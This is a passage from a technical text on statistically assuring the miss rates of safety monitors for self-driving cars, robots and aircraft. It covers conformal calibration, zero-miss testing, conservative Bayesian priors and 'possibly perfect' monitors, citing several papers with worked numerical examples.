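k/(n + 1).

Engineers choose the largest k that keeps this at or below ε, because a less extreme threshold causes fewer false alarms. Even k = 1 requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε, so they need at least

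n = 1/ε − 1

hazards.

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means every order of the n + 1 hazards is equally probable. Independent hazards from the same operating conditions are exchangeable, but 19 hazards from summer and a new one in snow are not. Engineers must also fix the scoring method before they look at the calibration hazards, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. They can't calibrate with hazards they used to train the score, because the monitor probably detects those more easily than new ones.

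### Driver alerts and robot grasps

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; first version 2021) applied this method to warning systems. In its main experiment, a neural network predicted the movements of other road users in two sets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Lyft. The score was a distance that treated anything in the car's direction of travel as closer. A hazard meant that another road user came too close by this measure, so most hazards were much milder than those in the running example.

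Trajectories from the same scene resemble one another, so Luo and colleagues drew only one from each scene. This left 50 to 70 hazards for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in Lyft. Across 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound. With a target miss rate of 5% on nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

In a second experiment, the system had to warn when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. The score was a neural network's estimate of the probability of success. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms for 11% of successful grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of failures and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%.

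Luo and colleagues then replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate still met the target, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A random score can't distinguish failures from successes, so a system that catches 95% of failures must also flag 95% of successes. The guarantee holds even for a useless score because it covers only misses.

The same happens when there are too few hazards. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning rule uses only the ranking of scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε from n hazards, its false-alarm rate is at least

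1 − (n + 1)ε.

With fewer than 1/ε − 1 hazards, even the most extreme threshold misses too often, so the rule must sometimes raise the alarm regardless of the score. Calibrating the example monitor to a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with 1,000 hazards would make it raise the alarm in at least 90% of safe situations.

To keep false alarms low, Luo and colleagues recommend using about 1.5/ε − 1 hazards for a target miss rate of ε, or roughly 30 for a 5% target. The method doesn't use safe situations, so engineers can collect hazards on purpose without invalidating the guarantee, as long as the mix of hazards matches real operation.

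### How large the saving is

Luo and colleagues contrast their method with standard statistical learning, which they say needs a number of hazards proportional to 1/ε². That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires far more hazards than necessary when misses are rare. They call this bound the tightest possible up to constants, but that is true only for error rates near one half. The zero-miss bound is a fairer comparison.

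| Guarantee | Hazards for a limit of 5% | Hazards for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, on average | 19 | 9,999 |
| Zero-miss test, 95% confidence | 59 | 29,956 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence | 600 | 150 million |

Conformal calibration therefore needs about a third as many hazards as a zero-miss test, however low the limit is.

A zero-miss test checks a fixed monitor, whereas calibration also chooses the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows that this choice doesn't require extra data. Its method sets thresholds for tasks such as cancer diagnosis, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. It also ranks the scores of known cases, but it limits the chance that the resulting classifier exceeds the permitted error rate, rather than the average error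 rate.

Let t be the threshold at which the monitor would miss exactly 5% of hazards. If engineers set the threshold at the most extreme of n hazards, the miss rate exceeds 5% only if none of the n lies beyond t. The probability of this is at most 0.95ⁿ, the same expression as in a zero-miss test, and it falls below 5% at n = 59. Engineers can therefore use the same 59 hazards to set the threshold and to support a bound on the resulting miss rate.

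### What an average guarantee leaves open

With 19 hazards, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the monitor's true miss rate is above 5%, even though the average over all possible sets of 19 hazards is exactly 5%. The table shows the result for three sizes of calibration set, each with the threshold at the most extreme hazard.

| Calibration hazards | Average miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Rate exceeded by one monitor in 20 |
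|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

More generally, if the scores have no ties, the true miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The usual conformal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains.

If engineers keep choosing the threshold for an average miss rate of 5%, more data makes a miss rate far from 5% less likely, but the chance of exceeding 5% doesn't fall towards zero. With 999 hazards and the threshold at the 50th most extreme, that chance is about 48%, though only one monitor in 20 has a miss rate above 6.2%.

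In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the miss rate also varied between random splits of the Lyft data. For a target of 6%, the standard deviation was 3.7 percentage points, which corresponds to a variance of 0.0014, though they describe the variance as very low. For a target of 2%, the standard deviation was 3.1 points, more than the target itself. Part of this variation comes from the limited number of hazards in each test.

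An average can still be the right measure for someone responsible for many separately calibrated monitors. If 1,000 manufacturers each calibrated a monitor on their own 19 hazards, the monitors would miss about 5% of hazards on average, although about 380 of them would miss more than 5%. Before any calibration data is collected, the average also determines the expected number of accidents.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may reassure a company with many cars less than an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. They attribute this difference to test situations that resemble one another. But all the cars in a fleet also share one threshold, which makes misses cluster even when the hazards are independent. With 19 calibration hazards, the probability of missing the first new hazard is 5%. If the monitor misses it, the probability of missing the next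 is 2/21, or 9.5%, because the first miss is evidence that the calibration set was an unlucky one.

In the running example, collecting 9,999 hazards takes about 100 million miles of ordinary driving, compared with 300 million for the zero-miss test. The resulting monitor has a 37% chance of exceeding its limit of 1 missed hazard in 10,000, and one such monitor in 20 would miss more than 3 in 10,000.

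At such low rates, a single undetected obstacle can also make the threshold useless. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 16,700 hazards, as with the original controller, because its sensor doesn't detect the obstacle at all. The score is the same as on an empty road, so no useful threshold can separate the two. A set of 9,999 hazards has a 45% chance of including at least one such case. If it does, the most extreme threshold would make the car brake on empty roads, even though the monitor was good enough with its old threshold.

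### Guarantees for the monitor in service

Many recent monitors still guarantee only an average miss rate. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built one that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeds a safe sideways acceleration. They calibrated it on 50 unsafe simulated flights, so the lowest target they could set was 1/51, or about 2%. To check the guarantee, they averaged the miss rates of ten monitors, each calibrated on a different set of 50 flights. The average met the target, but a pilot flies with only one monitor, and its miss rate can be higher than the target.

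Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues consider the average guarantee inadequate for safety-critical uses with little data in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). Their work concerns error margins for engineering predictions, but the same mathematics applies to monitors. With 100 calibration examples and a target error of 10%, about 46% of calibrated predictors exceed the target, and about 10% have an error rate above 14%. The paper's method instead uses a more extreme rank, so that the individual predictor meets its limit with a stated confidence. For a monitor with a 5% limit at 95% confidence, this rule requires at least 59 hazards to use the most extreme threshold, 93 to use the second most extreme and 124 to use the third.

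Two papers from November 2026 also give guarantees for the individual system:

- *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts failures of robots that act on camera images and written instructions. One of its calibration methods accepts a threshold only if exact binomial tests support limits on both missed failures and false alarms. If no threshold passes, it provides none. The tests allow an error risk of only 0.0025, and at that level a 5% limit on misses would take at least 117 recorded failures.
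- *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses an individual guarantee because the calibration data stay fixed while the car drives. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, so a 5% limit at 95% confidence would take 600 examples instead of 59.

Some conformal guarantees limit how often an alarm interrupts a successful run, not how often it misses a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrate alarms this way, using successful robot runs because they are easier to collect than failures. The second paper states that its calibration does not guarantee the detection of failures.

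### When conditions change after calibration

Sinha and colleagues tested a fallback controller on a taxiing aircraft, applying the method of Luo and colleagues to a whole run. The monitor's successive checks of the camera-based position estimate are closely related, so Sinha and colleagues take only one score from each calibration run, at the first moment when the estimate is wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. An alarm at or before that moment is early enough. Scores from separate runs are independent, so the bound applies to the first fault in a new run. The bound is the sum of the chosen risk level, the total-variation distance and a sample-size correction of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration runs that contain such a fault.

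They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in mixed weather and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and there were almost no false alarms for targets as low as 5%. With a target of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. But the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather, so the distance was zero and the experiment did not test that part of the bound. The experiment does show that engineers can recalibrate a monitor for new weather with 100 runs, whereas training the vision network took 40,000 images.

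*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) makes the same allowance for changed conditions in cruise control, but its guarantee covers only a single time step. If each step has a 5% risk of failure, the risk over ten steps could be as high as 50%.

Calibrating the threshold can change the conditions a monitor faces, because the monitor then intervenes at different moments. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) studied a simulated car that overtakes another with oncoming traffic. When a learned estimate of safety falls below a threshold, a second controller takes over. They calibrated the threshold on 10,000 situations, allowing a 6% chance that the estimate was too optimistic by more than the calibrated margin. Five versions of the system each drove 50 trips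 and crashed or left the road in 2% to 22% of them, compared with 46% without the second controller.

The worst version had the most cautious threshold. Tabbara and colleagues think that its second controller took over so early that it met situations missing from its training. They therefore add a second stage, in which they run the finished system on new trips and count the failures. They express the result as a beta distribution for the probability of a safe trip, which gives the same 95% bound as the Clopper–Pearson method. When all five versions worked together, the system failed on two of 50 trips, which gives an upper bound of 12% on the failure rate. For the example monitor, this second stage would again take about 30,000 hazards without a miss, so calibrating the threshold first would not reduce the testing needed.

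## Combining tests with proofs and earlier evidence

Even with a calibrated threshold, the example monitor must detect about 30,000 hazards in testing without a miss. That number applies when the assessor knows only the monitor's test results. Most assessors have also seen how the developers built it. They may have a proof that part of it works, and similar monitors may have been in service for years. Such evidence can replace some of the tests if the assessor can quantify it and defend the number.

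### The worst prior that fits a belief

Assessors can use Bayes' theorem to combine earlier evidence with test results, but they need a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate. Few assessors can justify one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that choosing a prior for mathematical convenience adds assumptions the assessor never meant to make. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

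Conservative Bayesian inference, which also handled doubts about independence, needs only the assessor's prior confidence θ that the miss rate is at most ε, a goal stricter than the limit p. It then uses the prior that fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence in the limit. After n independent hazards without a miss, this worst prior has only two possible miss rates:

- The probability θ sits exactly at ε. A monitor that meets the goal is then as bad as the goal allows, which makes its clean record as unlikely as possible.
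- The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p. An inadequate monitor is then only barely inadequate, so it passes the test as often as possible.

Nothing lies between ε and p, because any probability there would count in the monitor's favour. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in the limit as

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% when the first term is 19 times the second, so for small rates the test needs about

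n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

The table applies this to the example's limit of 1 in 10,000, with a goal of 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Hazards without a miss for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 56% | 30,000 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the monitor meets the goal needs just over a quarter of the hazards that the zero-miss test normally requires, while one who is 50% confident needs the full number.

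The goal also has to be well below the limit. With 90% prior confidence in a goal of 9 in 100,000, the test would need about 75,000 hazards, because a monitor that just meets the goal produces almost the same results as one that just exceeds the limit. No number of tests can support a claim stricter than the goal, since the assessor has given no reason to believe that any monitor is better than that.

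### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The tests with 8,300 and 30,000 hazards both give "95% confidence", but the term means different things. For the longer test, it means that a monitor exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. The same monitor has a 44% chance of passing the shorter test, which is therefore poor at catching bad monitors. The shorter test's 95% is the probability that this particular monitor meets the limit, and it comes mostly from the prior.

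Suppose 1,000 manufacturers each submit a monitor. 900 of the monitors are good and miss 1 hazard in 100,000, while the other 100 are bad and miss slightly more than 1 in 10,000. About 828 good monitors and 44 bad ones would get through 8,300 hazards without a miss, so 95% of those that pass would be good. If only 500 were good, 460 good monitors and 218 bad ones would pass, and only 68% of those that pass would be good. Assessors who wrongly assumed that 90% of the submitted monitors were good would still report 95%. The classical test has the same 5% error rate in both cases.

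The worst prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the 2019 paper, shows that a prior chosen to minimise confidence in a limit can understate the expected failure rate. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 hazards without a miss, the two-point prior above gives an expected miss rate of 1.8 in 100,000, while another prior that fits the same statement gives 4.9 in 100,000.

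### Mileage, failures and updates

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's question about self-driving cars. The limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the car has to drive 476 million miles without a death.

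If one death occurs during the test, however, the method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior under which all rates are equally likely. After a death, the worst prior is one under which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect. Its death rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which Zhao and colleagues take as the lowest that current technology allows, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

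The example monitor has the same problem. If the assessor rules out miss rates below 1 in a billion, one miss raises the number of hazards required from 8,300 to about 123,000, far more than the 47,400 that the classical one-miss test requires. If the assessor does not rule out a miss rate of zero, a single miss permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. So this approach helps most when nobody expects a miss.

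Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to software updates. Suppose an old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor gives a probability that the new version is no worse. If that probability is 100%, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99% it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement can rise because the assessor has replaced a 90% belief that the car meets a strict goal with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare.

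### Where the prior confidence comes from

An obvious objection is that most of the final confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who is 90% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 is already at least 90% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and the 8,300 hazards only halve the remaining doubt. Zhao and colleagues can reply that every Bayesian calculation depends on a prior, and that theirs is a single number that others can challenge. This is a good defense of the calculation, but the assessor still has to justify the number.

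They suggest starting from the record of similar systems: of those that developers verified in the same way, what share later turned out to be free of safety faults? Simulation without failures can then strengthen the figure. (An assessor must not count the same simulated hazards a second time as part of the n tests.)

A record that supports 90% is hard to assemble. To be 95% confident that at least nine in ten monitors from one development process meet the goal, assessors would need 29 earlier monitors that all met it. Showing by testing alone that one monitor misses at most 1 in 100,000 hazards takes 300,000 test hazards, so the whole record would take 8.7 million. Long service in many vehicles could provide that many hazards for a standard component, but not for the first monitor of its kind.

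Zhao and colleagues expect the strongest priors to come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. But they list turning such verification into a probability as future work.

### Extending operation step by step

An operator may not need to establish a miss rate before putting the first car on the road. It may be enough to know that an accident is unlikely during the next few months, and then use those months as evidence for later ones. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such a programme may grow.

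In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the system has no safety-relevant design faults and so will never cause an accident. The rest of the prior is again whatever gives the lowest confidence. For a given stated probability, the lowest justified confidence that the next period will be accident-free depends only on how long that period is compared with the accident-free operation so far.

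| Next period, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no faults needed for 95% confidence in no accidents |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

Littlewood and Strigini found that, without a favourable prior, a system that has run without failure has only an even chance of doing so for another period of the same length. A prior belief of 82% that the system is faultless raises this chance to 95%. For much longer future periods, reaching 95% requires a prior belief close to 95%, so past operation adds almost nothing.

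A growing fleet uses up its allowance of future operation faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total vehicle-months grow with the square of time. A record that supports k times as many future vehicle-months then supports only √(k + 1) − 1 times as much calendar time. For k = 5 this is 1.45, so a year without accidents supports about another 17 months. In one example, five vehicles run for two years, then ten more enter service every month. The period the operator can be confident about drops to ten months when production starts. If only three a month enter service for the first year, it stays above 15 months.

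Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a monitor has a high probability of being faultless if the vehicle operates in simple, controlled surroundings, such as a mine or factory. There, the monitor might only have to detect a fixed obstacle with LiDAR and brake. They do not claim this for cars on public roads, where there are many kinds of hazard and a monitor must not slow the car down too often.

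For road cars, a small upper limit on the accident rate can replace the assumption of a zero rate in early trials. If there is 80% confidence that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and each trial period must have 90% confidence of no accidents, each period can be three times as long as all operation so far. This approximation holds for about the first million kilometres. After that, the assumed accident rate adds noticeably to the risk.

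Any accident invalidates the argument, because it shows that the car is not faultless. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early operation, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming anyway for a car that should have one per 100 million kilometres. An update also undermines the argument unless the operator can show that it made the car no less safe. The scheme helps operators manage the risk of gradual deployment but does not establish a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Operators may find managing that risk more useful than establishing the rate.

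### A monitor that may be perfect

The probability of faultlessness is also useful when a complex controller has a very simple monitor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this use in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, with the Sizewell B power station in mind. The station's main protection software has about 100,000 lines of code, which made it implausible to claim that the software was correct. Its backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might argue that it has no design faults.

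Littlewood and Rushby call such a monitor "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it never misses, however long it operates. Let a be the probability that the controller creates a hazard on a given mile, and b the probability that the monitor is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

- A missed hazard requires the controller to create a hazard and the monitor to miss it.
- A perfect monitor misses nothing, so the monitor must be imperfect.
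- In the worst case, an imperfect monitor misses every hazard.

The probability of a missed hazard is therefore at most the probability that the controller creates one *and* the monitor is imperfect, which is

a × b.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that whether the controller creates a hazard is independent of whether the monitor is perfect. It does not assume that the controller and monitor fail independently. The monitor was either perfect or imperfect when its developers finished it, and this does not change from mile to mile. If a is known, learning that the monitor has a fault does not change the chance that the controller creates a hazard on the next mile. Fog may still make both fail together, but the bound allows for this by assuming that an imperfect monitor fails at every hazard.

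When two components can both fail, the product of their failure probabilities must be corrected for situations that make both more likely to fail, and engineers can rarely measure that correction. A perfect monitor would remain perfect after an update to the controller, however the update changed the mix of hazards.

For the example car to meet its limit, the probability that the monitor is imperfect must be at most 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible for well-verified software, so the car meets its limit only at the most optimistic value in that range. At 1 in 1,000, the bound is ten times the limit.

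This is an average over all the monitors that the same development process might produce. If 1 in 10,000 of them is imperfect, that one might miss every hazard while the others miss none. A short test would expose a monitor that bad. If an assessor is 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, the probability of a miss at the next hazard is at most 1 in 100 before any tests. After 37 hazards without a miss, it is at most 1 in 10,000, even for the least favourable kind of imperfection. If the assessor is only 90% sure at the start, reaching the same bound takes about 390 hazards without a miss.

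These small numbers depend entirely on the probability of perfection, for which there is little evidence. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 6 of the 27 programs (22%) never failed. Programs written for an experiment are a poor guide to formally verified monitors, but a claimed 99.99% probability of perfection is far above any proportion that researchers have counted.

### Uncertainty about both numbers

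In practice an assessor knows neither a nor b exactly, and the two beliefs may be linked. If the controller fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the monitor's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such common causes and assume that the whole system then fails on every demand. The bound becomes approximately

C + a × b.

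They consider values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for a and 1 in 100 for b plausible for a protection system, which gives a total of 2 in 100,000. Lowering both a and b to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would fall only to about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid describing the link by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that a is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that b is below 1 in 100, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 10 million. The two 5% doubts add up to 10% in the worst case, when they never overlap.

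The same beliefs barely constrain the expected failure probability, for which the bound is about 5%. The worst case here is the opposite one, in which both doubts are justified at the same time and the system always fails. If the assessor can also rule out values of a above 1 in 1,000 and of b above 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 5 in a million. (Littlewood and Povyakalo give 10 in a million because of a multiplication error.) The assessor's upper limits on a and b therefore matter more here than the optimistic claims.

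Tests do little to raise the probability that a monitor is perfect, because one with a tiny miss rate would pass them too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, report that in the worst case, confidence in perfection does not rise even after infinitely many successful tests. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that the system is unlikely to fail in its lifetime. For example, a reactor protection system that faces 100 demands in 50 years qualifies if its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 per demand.

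This makes tests useful again, but only in large numbers. In one of their examples, quasi-perfection means a failure probability of at most 1 in a million, and the assessor starts with about 10% doubt. The doubt falls to 4.7% after 1,000 tests, 2.5% after 100,000 and almost zero after 10 million. A fleet of cars would need a much stricter threshold than a reactor. If the fleet will meet a million hazards, a 99% chance of missing none requires a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 million.

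### False alarms and the wrong property

A reliable controller reduces the number of misses but not the number of false alarms, which the monitor can raise at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give the monitor a second probability of imperfection for false alarms. Multiplying this probability by the false-alarm rate of an imperfect monitor gives an upper bound on the overall false-alarm rate, excluding false alarms caused by shared parts such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby consider an imperfection probability of 1 in 1,000 useful for misses. If a false alarm is dangerous, the probability for false alarms may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise one.

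This is demanding for the example car. If its monitor makes ten decisions a second, it makes about 7 million between one hazard and the next, so a false-alarm probability of 1 in a million per decision would cause about seven unnecessary emergency stops for every real hazard.

Efforts to prevent false alarms can also cause misses. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms.

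In May 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 worked as its designers had specified. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

This monitor met its specification, but proving that would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for the link between what a monitor checks and the danger it is meant to detect. That link holds in some situations but not in others, so engineers have to measure how often it fails.

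### Whether a learned perception monitor could qualify

A monitor that recognises pedestrians with a neural network depends on this kind of link. The network cannot be proved perfect, because there is no complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Salako and Zhao likewise did not allow for the possibility that self-driving software based on machine learning is free of faults.

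Avoiding machine learning does not guarantee a perfect monitor either. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues built uses conventional software and a simple rule but missed between 24% and 46% of hazards. A short program can have no programming errors and still be far from perfect in the sense that the a × b bound requires.

Engineers can divide the monitor into perception and braking logic. The braking logic, which takes distances and speeds and decides whether to brake, might be perfect. Perception cannot be, so engineers have to estimate its miss rate from tests. The monitor's miss rate is then at most the miss rate of perception plus the probability that the logic is imperfect. In the example, perception alone would still need to face about 30,000 hazards without a miss, and slightly more if part of the allowed miss rate is reserved for possible flaws in the logic.

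### Proving part of the input space

A proof can still reduce the number of tests if it covers most hazards but not all. Let r be the share of hazards that the proof leaves open. If the monitor misses a share m of these and none of the others, its overall miss rate is r × m. To keep this below the limit p, m must be below p/r, which takes

3.0r/p

hazards from the open part without a miss. As with importance sampling, a proof for every routine hazard would leave 0.5% open and reduce the example's test to 150 hazards. If r is no larger than p, no tests are needed, because the monitor would meet the limit even if it missed every open hazard.

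Ray and Thakkar make this comparison for a program that may fail once in a billion runs. If a proof covers all but 1 in 1,000 inputs, 3 million runs on the rest are enough, instead of 3 billion on all inputs. If it covers all but 1 in a million, 3,000 runs are enough. These figures come from the formula, not an experiment.

They also built a tool, DiSE, that looks for such proofs automatically. It groups the inputs into regions by the branches they take through the program. At each step it either runs the program on random inputs from one region or uses a solver to try to prove that all inputs in a region give the same result. It picks whichever step is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty more for the computation it takes.

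In one example, a small monitoring program always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.4% of use. One solver call settles that region. The solver cannot handle the rule for larger inputs, so the tool samples only those inputs, and each run provides about 176 times as much information as a run on an input drawn from ordinary use.

Ray and Thakkar tested the tool on 126 programs from a public benchmark, with an assumed distribution of inputs. It determined the failure rate exactly for 59 programs, which sampling cannot do. But plain sampling gave the narrower interval for 62 programs, so a proof is not always worth the effort.

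This is harder to apply to a car. DiSE handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and leaves unresolved whatever its solver cannot analyse. That suits braking logic but not a neural network that processes images. The calculation also assumes that the distribution of inputs is known exactly, whereas engineers must estimate r from real hazards.

Suppose they prove that the example monitor brakes in time whenever the obstacle reflects enough laser points in several consecutive scans. They then record 1,000 real hazards, which takes about 10 million miles of driving, and find five in which the obstacle did not reflect enough points. If they allow a 2.5% risk of error for this count and another 2.5% for the test, they can take r, the share of hazards the proof does not cover, to be at most 1.2%. They then need to stage about 430 hazards of that kind without a miss. This reduces the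 driving required from 300 million miles to 10 million.

The staged hazards must match the open ones on the road, including dark clothing, wet surfaces and anything else that weakens the reflection. The count of five must also be complete. If the reference sensors missed the same poorly reflecting obstacles as the monitor, the true r would be higher, and neither the proof nor the 430 tests would reveal it.
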